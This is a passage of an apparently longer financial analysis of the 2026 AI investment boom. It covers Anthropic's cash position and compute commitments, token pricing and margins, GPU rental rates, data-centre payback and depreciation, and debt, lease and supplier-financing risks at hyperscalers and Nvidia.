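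Gurley grouped Anthropic with OpenAI in March, and he had good reason to worry about it then. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion that quarter on revenue of $4.7 billion. But within months it was bringing in more cash than it spent. The economist Brad DeLong found it "a real shock" that Anthropic might be seriously profitable. Part of his explanation is that other companies own the data centres while Anthropic keeps the margin. Anthropic spent $482 million on capital projects in the first half of the year, less than 3% of its revenue.

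### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic pays for other companies' data centres through long contracts, and by the beginning of November it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and almost all of the rest by 2045. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value.

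Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend itself. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of signed business yet to deliver, or about one dollar for every $65 of its own commitments. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, but they could also cut that spending quickly. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

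The November share sale made these promises much easier to keep. On 17 November, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising at most $64 billion. A day later it sold 980 million at $83, or about $81 billion. The banks then bought their full allowance of extra shares. The company received $91.6 billion, not counting the proceeds from a few shares sold by existing shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Another $26 billion came from a private sale to Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip maker TSMC. Several of these companies sell computing or chips to Anthropic, so that part of the money is a circular deal of the sort Gurley complains about, while the rest came from investors who had seen the accounts.

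Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The new money raised that to about $264 billion, not counting fees or whatever the company earned or spent in the autumn.

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. Roughly calculated, if revenue stayed at that level, the company would take in about $340 billion by the end of 2030. It would owe $447.5 billion under its contracts and nearly $80 billion in other cash costs, if those continued at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic could cover the shortfall of about $185 billion with money left over. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the shortfall would be about $350 billion, and Anthropic would run out of money before the end of 2030 unless it could raise more or get out of some of its contracts.

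So Anthropic looks able to stay solvent for several years unless its sales fall a long way, but staying profitable will be harder. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio on the $69.8 billion due by September 2027, it would need $120 billion of revenue in the 12 months to that date, 50% more than Sacra's October estimate. Some of the money will buy chips that last for years, so their cost will be spread over that time. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun buying equipment for data centres that others run, so its capital expenditure should rise sharply from its tiny level in early 2026.

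Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has ordered. If he is right, its commitments will grow along with its revenue and, like OpenAI, it could grow faster without ever quite covering its costs.

### Gross margin and the price of tokens

Gross margin is the share of revenue that remains after a company has paid the direct costs of serving its customers. If a lab charges $100 and spends $60 on running the model, its gross margin is 40%, and it has to pay for research, salaries and everything else from the remaining $40. Software companies often have gross margins above 70% because serving another customer costs them almost nothing, while an AI lab has to run expensive chips for every answer.

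Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on all its computing, including research and training, so the computing it used to serve customers must have cost less. Sacra rightly warns that this figure doesn't establish a gross margin, which may also include other costs. But it is strong evidence against Zitron's claim that no lab makes money on inference, because Anthropic had 42 cents of each dollar left after paying for both inference and training.

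Whether the margin lasts depends on prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Growing use added many times more revenue than the cuts removed.

If the price of a token falls by half, customers have to use twice as many for a lab's revenue to stay the same. If they use three times as many, revenue rises by half. The lab's profit also depends on its costs. If the cost of producing each token also falls by half, the lab keeps its gross margin. If it falls by only a quarter, tokens that used to sell for $100 and cost $60 now sell for $50 and cost $45, so the margin shrinks from 40% to 10%. The lab would lose money on each token here only if its costs fell by less than a sixth.

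In *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*, the sceptical analyst Vaughn Cordle thinks the labs lose whether tokens are expensive or cheap, because customers resist high prices and low prices shrink revenue. His argument holds only if customers don't use much more when prices fall, and Anthropic's customers did use much more. A guest on Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thought the company could increase revenue despite falling prices if use grew faster than prices declined. There is better evidence for Cordle's view at OpenAI, where Landymore reports that revenue stalled in the autumn because customers had stopped increasing their spending.

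Cheap rivals limit what either lab can charge. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, sent about 68% of its tokens to open models, which anyone can download and run. O'Driscoll expected open models to process most tokens while the leading labs still collected most of the revenue.

Benchmark's Ev Randle thinks whether the labs can make a profit depends on how much further AI can improve. In an interview that 董 reports, he said that open models could already meet all the everyday needs of someone like his mother. If progress reached a ceiling and open models could do 95% of what the best ones do, he said, the labs would be in a very frightening position. But he said they could charge almost any price if their models learned to improve themselves.

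### The cost of the next model

A lab can make money on every model and still lose money every year. Suppose it spends $1 billion to train a model that earns $2 billion after the cost of serving customers. While customers are using that model, the lab spends $5 billion to train the next one, so it loses $3 billion that year. If the next model earns $10 billion and its successor costs $25 billion, the loss grows to $15 billion, even though each model has earned twice what it cost to train. The losses end only when the next model costs no more to train than the current one earns.

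Anthropic was in this position in 2025. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* lists leaked figures of $4.1 billion for training and a gross margin of 40%. On revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, that margin would have left about $1.8 billion, less than half the cost of training. By the third quarter of 2026, training and inference together took 58% of revenue, so training took a much smaller share than in 2025. The leaked figures may be unreliable, but small errors would not explain such a large change.

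The labs cannot easily save money by skipping a model. OpenAI's sales stalled after customers were disappointed with GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower summer partly on models that users disliked while OpenAI had an impressive one. Many companies use both labs and move their work to whichever has the better model that month, so training is more like a recurring expense than a one-time investment.

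### The start-ups behind the leaders

Gurley's firmest prediction was that 30 or 40 start-ups could not all become profitable. The clearest test so far is Poolside, which trained AI models for programming. SaaStr reports that Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips that was due to start running in January. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster.

Nvidia then agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence to the system Poolside used to build its models, and to invest another $1 billion. It offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's engineers, while the three founders stayed at the company. Harry Stebbings, an early investor and one of the podcast's hosts, said his firm would make about 15 times its money.

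Poolside needed more capital than investors would supply, as Gurley had predicted, yet its early backers made a fortune. A count of start-ups that closed or sold for less than their investors had put in would therefore leave it out. The rescue depended on Nvidia, which earns its money from the boom. In a reset, Nvidia would have less to spend on rescues just as more start-ups needed them.

Stebbings said every investor he spoke to had lost interest in "neo labs", the newer companies that train their own models. O'Driscoll thought that only four or five companies could afford to finance a leading model, and that venture capital had long been too small to do so. If so, most of the start-ups trying to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic will have to find a rich partner, change their business or close.

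A start-up that builds on other companies' models needs less capital, but its sales can be misleading. Randle said that a growing software company used to remove its risks one at a time, showing first that people wanted the product, then that it could make money on each customer, and then that the market was large enough. A big company was therefore usually a safe one. In AI, he said, a company can have revenue well above $1 billion without having shown that it can make money on each customer or that its product will stay different from its rivals'. He thought the risk of a large loss might even increase with size.

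This is close to Gurley's worry about selling a dollar for 80 cents, and it comes from a partner at his old firm who is still investing in AI. Randle is optimistic about demand for inference, which he compared to a waterfall. He also thinks a high gross margin can be a bad sign in an AI product, because it may mean customers are not using the AI.

Cursor, one of Benchmark's investments, shows that a company can repair bad unit economics. It first sold unlimited use for less than it cost to provide. It then capped that use, built its own models, one of them based on a free Chinese model, and reached a valuation of $60 billion. O'Driscoll pointed out that Cursor had hundreds of thousands of customers to improve its margins on, but that he could name plenty of companies whose margins started bad and stayed bad.

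He was less sure about companies that sell training data, such as Mercor, another Benchmark investment. Mercor's annualised revenue was passing $2.5 billion, and it was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of its previous round. But O'Driscoll said such companies have only three to five customers. If one large lab cut its spending to save cash, a supplier like Mercor could lose a fifth or more of its sales at once.

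## Whether data centres earn back their cost

Companies that build data centres also depend heavily on a few AI labs, and their spending is still rising fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of their quarterly reports.

| | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for all of 2026 |
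|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

In January, forecasts for the year totalled about $640 billion. Some of the increase since then pays for more expensive parts rather than more computing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August that the company faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory" (Sterling, 2026, *Bubble or Boom?*).

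The companies expect to increase their spending again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their total will probably reach a trillion dollars. They would then spend roughly as much in 2026 and 2027 combined as in all their previous years.

### Capex compared with sales

In February, Todd Castagno, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, compared this spending with the companies' sales. According to Rogelberg, he expected capex to equal 34% of sales in 2026 and 37% in 2028, compared with 32% around 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. If the hyperscalers keep leasing data centres as well as building them, counting the leases as spending raises the figures to 38% and 45%.

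Castagno's forecast of about $2 trillion in spending from 2026 through 2028 already looks low. The four companies' plans for 2026 and Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for 2027 add up to more than $1.7 trillion. Unless sales also beat Castagno's forecast, the ratio will be higher than he expected.

A high ratio of equipment spending to sales is a warning about future costs. Suppose a company with $100 billion of sales spends $34 billion every year on equipment that lasts six years. It spreads the cost of each purchase over those six years, so the first purchase reduces its profit by only $5.7 billion a year. By the sixth year it is recording part of the cost of six purchases, and the annual charge reaches $34 billion. If sales haven't grown by then, the charge will equal about a third of sales. Today's profits therefore don't include most of the cost of today's spending.

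The ratio can't show whether the spending will pay off, because it leaves out what the new equipment will earn. It also mixes AI with everything else the companies do. Most of Amazon's sales come from shopping, which needs little AI, and most of Alphabet's come from advertising. Having those businesses doesn't make the data centres more profitable, but they would continue if AI disappointed, so a company could survive a bad investment that would have bankrupted a young telephone company in 2001.

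Cloud revenue is a better guide, and it is growing fast. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that it more than doubled at Google and rose 48% at Microsoft's Azure in the third quarter. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. However, part of this revenue comes from AI labs spending their investors' money.

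### Payback on a $10 billion data centre

The payback period is the time a data centre takes to earn back its cost. 鲍 reports that Sacks based his confidence in neoclouds on CoreWeave's own figure of two and a half years, on a typical five-year contract. Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, had given that figure to *All-In* in March.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and rents it out for five years at $5 billion a year. Electricity, staff and upkeep cost $1 billion a year, which leaves $4 billion. The data centre earns back its cost in two and a half years and earns another $10 billion over the rest of the contract, before interest and tax.

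Suppose instead that rents were 30% lower when the company signed the contract. It would receive $3.5 billion a year, but its running costs would still be $1 billion, so it would keep $2.5 billion and need four years to recover its money.

| Yearly rent | Left after running costs | Payback | Surplus over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $4 billion | 2.5 years | $10 billion |
| $4 billion (20% lower) | $3 billion | 3.3 years | $5 billion |
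| $3.5 billion (30% lower) | $2.5 billion | 4 years | $2.5 billion |
| $3 billion (40% lower) | $2 billion | 5 years | Nothing |

A four-year payback on a five-year contract earns the owner only about 8% a year if the data centre is worth nothing when the contract ends, compared with 29% when payback takes two and a half years. Chamath Palihapitiya put CoreWeave's average interest rate at about 8.5%. A company that borrowed the whole $10 billion at that rate would lose a little money, even though it recovered the data centre's cost a year before the contract ended.

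How much the owner makes also depends on what happens after year five. The building and its power connection should still be useful, and the chips may be too. In the last row of the table, any profit has to come from those later years.

A fixed-price contract protects the owner if market rents fall during its term, provided the customer keeps paying. CoreWeave's payback period of two and a half years may therefore be accurate for contracts it has already signed, but far too short for those it signs in 2027 if rents have fallen by then.

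Some owners have much less protection. Elon Musk's SpaceX rents computing power to other AI companies, and Anthropic supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), but after early 2027 it can cancel on 90 days' notice. From then on, SpaceX can count on only about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion.

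Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the arrangement would end by the middle of 2027, but Musk says Anthropic told him it would very likely want to rent much more. Nobody can calculate a payback period for those chips until it is clear which account is right.

### Burry's charge about depreciation

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the chip and subtracts a share from each year's profit. This yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company buys $100 billion of chips, depreciation is $16.7 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and $33.3 billion if it expects three. Choosing six years instead of three makes its reported profit $16.7 billion higher in each of the first three years.

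The longer schedule is accurate if the chips last six years, but if they become worthless after three, the company still has $50 billion of them on its books and has to write off the full amount at once.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks technology companies depreciate their equipment over too many years. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Microsoft and Alphabet have lengthened the assumed lives of some servers to between four and six years. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry argues that each one makes its predecessors less valuable. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports his estimate that the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

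"Fraud" is too strong a word for a choice the companies disclose. Alphabet, for example, told investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation with a different figure.

But the sums have become very large. Alphabet said that servers and networking made up about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter. If the same share holds for the four companies' $730 billion, they will spend about $475 billion on such equipment in 2026. Spreading that cost over six years gives an annual expense of $79 billion, compared with $158 billion over three years. On this rough estimate, using the longer period for equipment bought in 2026 alone could overstate profits by $79 billion a year until 2029, more than Burry's estimate for the whole industry. Some of the equipment is ordinary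 networking gear that ages more slowly than AI chips, so the overstatement would be smaller even if Burry is right about the chips.

Depreciation doesn't change the payback period, because the company has already spent the cash. Payback depends on how long customers will pay for the chips. A chip on CoreWeave's best contracts has to earn rent for only two and a half years to pay back its cost, so CoreWeave could still make a profit even if Burry is right that chips last three years. During a fixed contract, the customer bears most of the risk that the chips go out of date, because it has to keep paying the old price while its rivals rent better ones.

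### How long older chips stay in use

Nvidia has answered Burry by saying that its customers are still using the old chips. Kress said in August that the company's computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", and that supply would fall short at least until its 2028 financial year ends in January 2028. Nvidia was also still selling Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said that rents for some older chips had risen as newer ones came out. Horowitz thinks chips now last six to eight years, up from three to five.

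Neoclouds rented out the H100, a Hopper chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, for $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, so a study that relied on advertisements would have overstated the rent on this older chip by 29%.

Older chips are useful partly because many jobs don't need the best ones. A company can train its next model on new chips and use the old ones to answer customers' questions. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by the data company Ornn in September, argues that open models will keep older Nvidia chips in use for longer. It compared 11 open models with eight closed ones, which customers can use only through the company that made them. The cheapest open model cost about a fifth as much per task as a closed model of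 similar ability. Customers who switch to open models need chips to run them on, and they can rent older ones.

This evidence shows that a chip keeps some value after its successor appears. It doesn't show that a chip stays useful for six years, because no H100 will reach that age until 2028. The companies also bought most of their AI chips much more recently, so they have very little experience of what a five-year-old AI chip can earn.

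The high rents also come from a period of shortage, when customers who can't get new chips pay well for old ones. Duprey accepts that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could weaken demand for older chips. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep, so the chip may still be in use in its sixth year while earning far less than the owner needed.

If a site has no spare power, its owner may replace chips that still work, because new ones can do more with the same electricity. But an old chip that is already plugged in may earn more than a new one in a warehouse.

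### From shortage to falling rents

Until early November 2026, nearly all the evidence suggested a shortage of computing power. Amazon had sold almost all its capacity for 2027, and Anthropic had paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term computing. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said at the end of October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

Chip rents supported her view. Parekh reports that the rent of Nvidia's B200, one of the Blackwell chips, was 48% higher in late November than in late August, even though it had begun to fall by then. Rents rose while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% over the same months, so use must have grown very quickly.

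The chip rental market turned in November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gave figures for the last week of the month from Ornn, which tracks what customers actually pay to use one chip for an hour.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Fall from the autumn peak |
|---|---|---|
| B300 (newest Blackwell) | $10.87 | 24% since mid-October |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $9.07 | 8.8% since 8 November |
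| H200 (Hopper) | $6.53 | 16% since 11 November |

SpaceX cut the rent on small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Small customers had been paying a premium because they could not find chips elsewhere, and they no longer had to pay it.

Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, according to SemiAnalysis. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rent. An owner that expected the shortage to last would have no reason to offer such a discount months in advance.

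Rents on long contracts matter more for payback than hourly rents, and they may have fallen further. In *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, The Information reported that a sudden surplus was testing the belief in endless demand for Nvidia's chips. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within a few weeks, according to the summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

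A fall of that size would lengthen the $10 billion data centre's payback from two and a half years to between four and five. Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, said he had just rented Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average. That smaller fall would mean a payback of a little over three years. Burry wrote that if the reports were true, the decline had only begun.

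Lower rents should eventually make chips cheaper too, since data centre owners will order fewer of them. The bank Mizuho has studied what would happen to Nvidia if its prices fell by 4% to 13%. If chips and networking make up $6.5 billion of the $10 billion cost, even a 13% cut would save a new owner only about $850 million and shorten a four-year payback to 3.7 years. The cut would not help owners who had already bought chips at the old price.

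### Reasons to doubt a glut

Three weeks of falling prices don't prove that there are too many chips, and the fall was uneven. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rental prices for both Hopper chips also rose.

According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk says that only groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer are getting cheaper to rent, and that the large, tightly connected clusters used to train models cost more than before. Musk has a financial interest in this claim because SpaceX rents out chips, but the distinction makes sense, since a lab can't train a leading model on chips scattered among dozens of small owners.

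Part of the surplus arose because the United States barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in South-East Asia, and the owners began offering that computing to American customers instead. This could be a one-off shock that the market absorbs in a few months, but the owners still need other customers to replace the rent the Chinese companies paid.

A greater worry for owners is that some renters have more computing power than they need. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). One is a well-known company that takes in tens of millions of dollars a month, according to Faisal (2026) in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. It has to pay for its chips even when they stand idle between training runs.

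Idle rented chips weaken the best evidence of a shortage. When Amazon says it has sold out, it is counting what customers have agreed to rent, so a company that rents 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 adds 10,000 to the total. Customers are especially likely to order too much in a shortage, because they fear they won't get another chance. Once chips become easier to find, these customers stop ordering and offer their spare chips to others, competing with the owners they rented from. Demand can therefore shrink quickly even if people use AI as much as before. Nobody has published a count of how much rented computing is idle, so the few cases that brokers describe could be exceptions.

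Supply will also grow. In June JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, an increase of 43%, and each newer chip will do more work. For rents not to fall, demand for computing has to grow faster than that.

### Chips waiting for electricity

Not all the chips that companies have bought are in use. Business Insider reported in October that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment before it could install it, with about $3 billion more arriving each month, according to Sterling. Amazon said it routinely keeps hardware near the sites where it will be installed. It has not said how much is waiting or for how long. Jassy has given assurances that Amazon orders servers only a few months ahead, but that is less reassuring if the building isn't ready when they arrive.

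Delay is expensive because equipment loses value while it sits in a warehouse. If $5 billion of chips have a useful life of six years, each month of waiting wastes about $69 million of their value, or twice that if Burry is right that they last three years. Companies usually start to depreciate equipment only once it is ready to use, so their reported profits may not show the loss.

Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be short of 32 gigawatts of power through 2028, about a third of what they will need. Microsoft has already lowered its capex forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data centres late. These delays help explain why customers are short of computing while equipment sits unused. They also keep rents up, because owners can't rent out chips that have no electricity. If many delayed sites open together in 2027 or 2028, chips bought over several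 years will come onto the market at once.

### The fibre-optic comparison

Rents have so far fallen much less than the price of bandwidth did after 1999. By late November, the rent on a B200 had fallen by less than a tenth from its peak. Horowitz remembers bandwidth falling to a thirtieth of its old price. A fall that large would cut the rent on the example data centre from $5 billion to about $170 million, and the owner would save money by switching it off.

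The fibre collapse happened partly because telephone companies buried too much cable, and partly because engineers learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more data than its owner had planned for. Better chips and software can likewise get more work out of each data centre. Meta told investors in October that its AI model Muse was very expensive to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta would then need more chips for Muse only if people used it at least ten times as much. Demand in the wider market has easily met this condition since August, but internet traffic was also growing fast when bandwidth prices collapsed.

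The biggest difference is how fast the assets age, which gives AI companies less time to wait for customers than fibre owners had. A fibre cable could lie unused for five years and then carry traffic for decades. Suppose each asset loses value evenly over its life. After five idle years, $10 billion of cable that lasts 25 years would still be worth $8 billion. A $10 billion data centre might have $6.5 billion of equipment that lasts six years and a $3.5 billion building that lasts 20. After five idle years it would be worth $3.7 billion, with $1.1 billion in the equipment and $2.6 billion in the building.

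Unused fibre held down bandwidth prices for years because it didn't wear out. Chips have shorter lives, so if data centre owners stopped buying them, much of the surplus would be out of date within a few years. Rents could then recover sooner than bandwidth prices did, though perhaps too late for owners with large debts. The buildings and their power connections would last much longer. Alphabet expects its data centres to be useful for seven to 40 years, and if electricity is as scarce as Morgan Stanley thinks, someone will want them even if their first owners fail.

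## How the spending is financed and where it could fail

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for their data centres mainly out of profits. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow turned negative during 2026 at most of the American hyperscalers, meaning that they spent more cash than their businesses brought in, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). The ECB also cited forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030.

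A company that takes in $100 billion from its operations and spends $120 billion on data centres has negative free cash flow. It can still report a large profit, but it has to get the other $20 billion by drawing on savings, issuing shares or borrowing. It can also rent a data centre that someone else has borrowed to build.

A company that borrows to build data centres must keep repaying the debt even if they don't attract customers. If it built them out of profits instead, it could stop building when demand fell short and lose only what it had already spent.

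### The growth of AI debt

By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year to pay for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, which 樊 (2026) summarises in *美联储重磅报告*. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the bonds issued in 2026 by financially strong American companies outside finance, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The Fed put the total outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion, not counting loans from private funds, which are harder to trace.

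Lenders have so far been willing to finance the strongest companies. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote in a letter to members of the European Parliament on 6 November that heavy borrowing had raised the hyperscalers' interest costs in both dollars and euros, but that European investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. Seven large technology companies had a little over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets at mid-year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That is slightly more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

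Investors who buy shares have been putting in less money since the spring. In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026), the technology strategist Mark Minevich notes that global AI funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $103.3 billion in the third. OpenAI's $122 billion round made up about half of the first-quarter total, so the fall looks less alarming without it. Investors still had plenty of money for a lab they liked, and Anthropic's listing raised $91.6 billion in November.

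### Leases that are not yet debt

The companies have promised to pay far more than they have borrowed. The ECB estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments by mid-2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. 9fin, a news service for credit investors, found $2.7 trillion, or 77% of everything owed, in a group that also included satellite operators. The totals differ because they cover different companies and kinds of commitment.

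Leases on unfinished data centres account for much of the growth. The rating agency Moody's (2026) calculated in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* that, by the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had agreed to pay $969 billion in future rent, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun. The $662 billion was almost three times the $231 billion of a year before and equalled 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it. Microsoft's off-balance-sheet lease commitments grew especially fast, from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to 9fin.

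Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it can start using the building or equipment. A lease signed today on a building that will be finished in 2029 is therefore binding but not yet recorded as a liability. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, told Fortune (2026) that the hyperscalers had not "avoided a liability through structuring" and that the $662 billion was "yet to be on the balance sheet".

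Some costs can stay out of the accounts even after a lease begins. Data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but many new ones run for only about as long as the chips are useful, with an option to renew. A company counts the rent for the later years only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70%. A landlord who puts up a huge, specialised building wants more protection than a short lease gives, so the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed sum. The tenant records an expected payment under the guarantee only once that payment becomes probable.

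A company with a 60% chance of renewing can therefore leave out both the later rent and the guarantee, even though it will have to pay one or the other unless the building keeps its value.

Meta financed its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture, which borrowed most of the $27 billion it needed. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the venture, so the full debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Meta has agreed to pay about $12.3 billion in rent for an initial four years from 2029 and can renew for up to 20 years in all. It has also guaranteed the value of the site, up to a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left in 2033, when the threshold might be $24 billion, and the site was worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion on top of the rent it had already paid. At the end of 2025 Meta had recorded no liability for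 the guarantee, because it did not think a payment was probable.

Like Zitron's total, the $4 trillion overstates what the companies could lose, because much of it is future spending. The Moody's figures also aren't discounted for when the rent is due. At 5% interest, a company can cover a $1 billion payment due in ten years by setting aside $614 million today. But leasing does leave a company with fewer choices, because it has to pay the rent and can't sell the data centre or borrow against it as an owner could.

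Obligations like these have returned to a company's books at a bad time before. In December 2007, Citigroup brought $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet investment vehicles back onto its books to prevent forced sales. The ECB's bad case for AI would unfold more slowly. The leases would begin on schedule, adding to the hyperscalers' recorded debts, and if earnings had disappointed by then, their credit ratings would suffer.

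### A circular deal, step by step

Nvidia gives a great deal of financial support to the companies that buy its chips. It owns shares in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. Minevich reports that it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data centre campus built for OpenAI, and has agreed to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. According to the Fed, chip makers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers have pledged to lenders.

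A simplified deal, with invented figures, shows how such support works:

1. A neocloud wants $10 billion of Nvidia chips but has only $1 billion of its own.
2. Nvidia buys $1 billion of new shares in the neocloud.
3. Lenders worry that the chips will lose their value quickly, so Nvidia guarantees that they will be worth at least $4 billion in three years. The lenders then provide the remaining $8 billion.
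4. The neocloud pays Nvidia $10 billion. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, Nvidia earns $7 billion on the sale before its other costs.
5. The neocloud rents the chips to an AI lab and repays the lenders out of the rent.

If the lab keeps paying, the lenders get their money back and Nvidia's shares in the neocloud probably gain value. If the lab stops paying after three years, when the neocloud still owes $4 billion and the chips would sell for only $1.5 billion, Nvidia would have to pay the $2.5 billion difference under its guarantee and would probably lose its $1 billion investment too.

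Even then, Nvidia would have lost $3.5 billion on a sale that earned it $7 billion. A supplier with such high margins can still profit when its customer fails, so it has a reason to support customers that a cautious bank would turn away. The $10 billion sale would have misled an investor who took it as evidence of demand, because the neocloud put in only a tenth of the money and the lenders were relying on Nvidia.

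The ECB warns that such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". Boris Vujčić, the bank's vice-president, wrote in his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that when suppliers finance their customers, it is hard to tell how much those customers would buy without the help. These deals can also affect profits. Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and when Anthropic's valuation rises, they record a gain as "other income", although no customer has paid them anything.

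### When supplier finance is ordinary business

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and the sales are real because the buyers repay the loans from wages they earn elsewhere. Likewise, if CoreWeave buys chips on credit and rents them to Microsoft, which pays the rent with money from its own customers, the demand is real no matter who financed the purchase. But if the rent comes from a lab that pays it with its suppliers' investments, the demand will last only as long as the suppliers keep investing.

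The terms of the financing also matter. A loan at the normal rate changes very little if the customer could have borrowed elsewhere, but guaranteeing a loan that nobody would otherwise have made produces a sale that would not have happened. In the late 1990s, the telephone equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to young telephone companies so they could buy its products. When those companies failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the sales.

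By these standards, Nvidia's investment in Anthropic looks fairly harmless, because Anthropic's business now brings in more cash than it uses. The Ohio guarantee is more questionable. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so it will pay much of its rent with investors' money, and its landlord evidently wanted a stronger company to guarantee the lease.

Nvidia rejects the charge that it props up its own sales. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, it denied any resemblance to Enron and said that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it had invested in earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia. That reply has since become less convincing. By July 2026, Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments exceeded the revenue it later reported for its best quarter. The $500 billion financing platforms it announced in August would also use the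 chips as collateral for loans.

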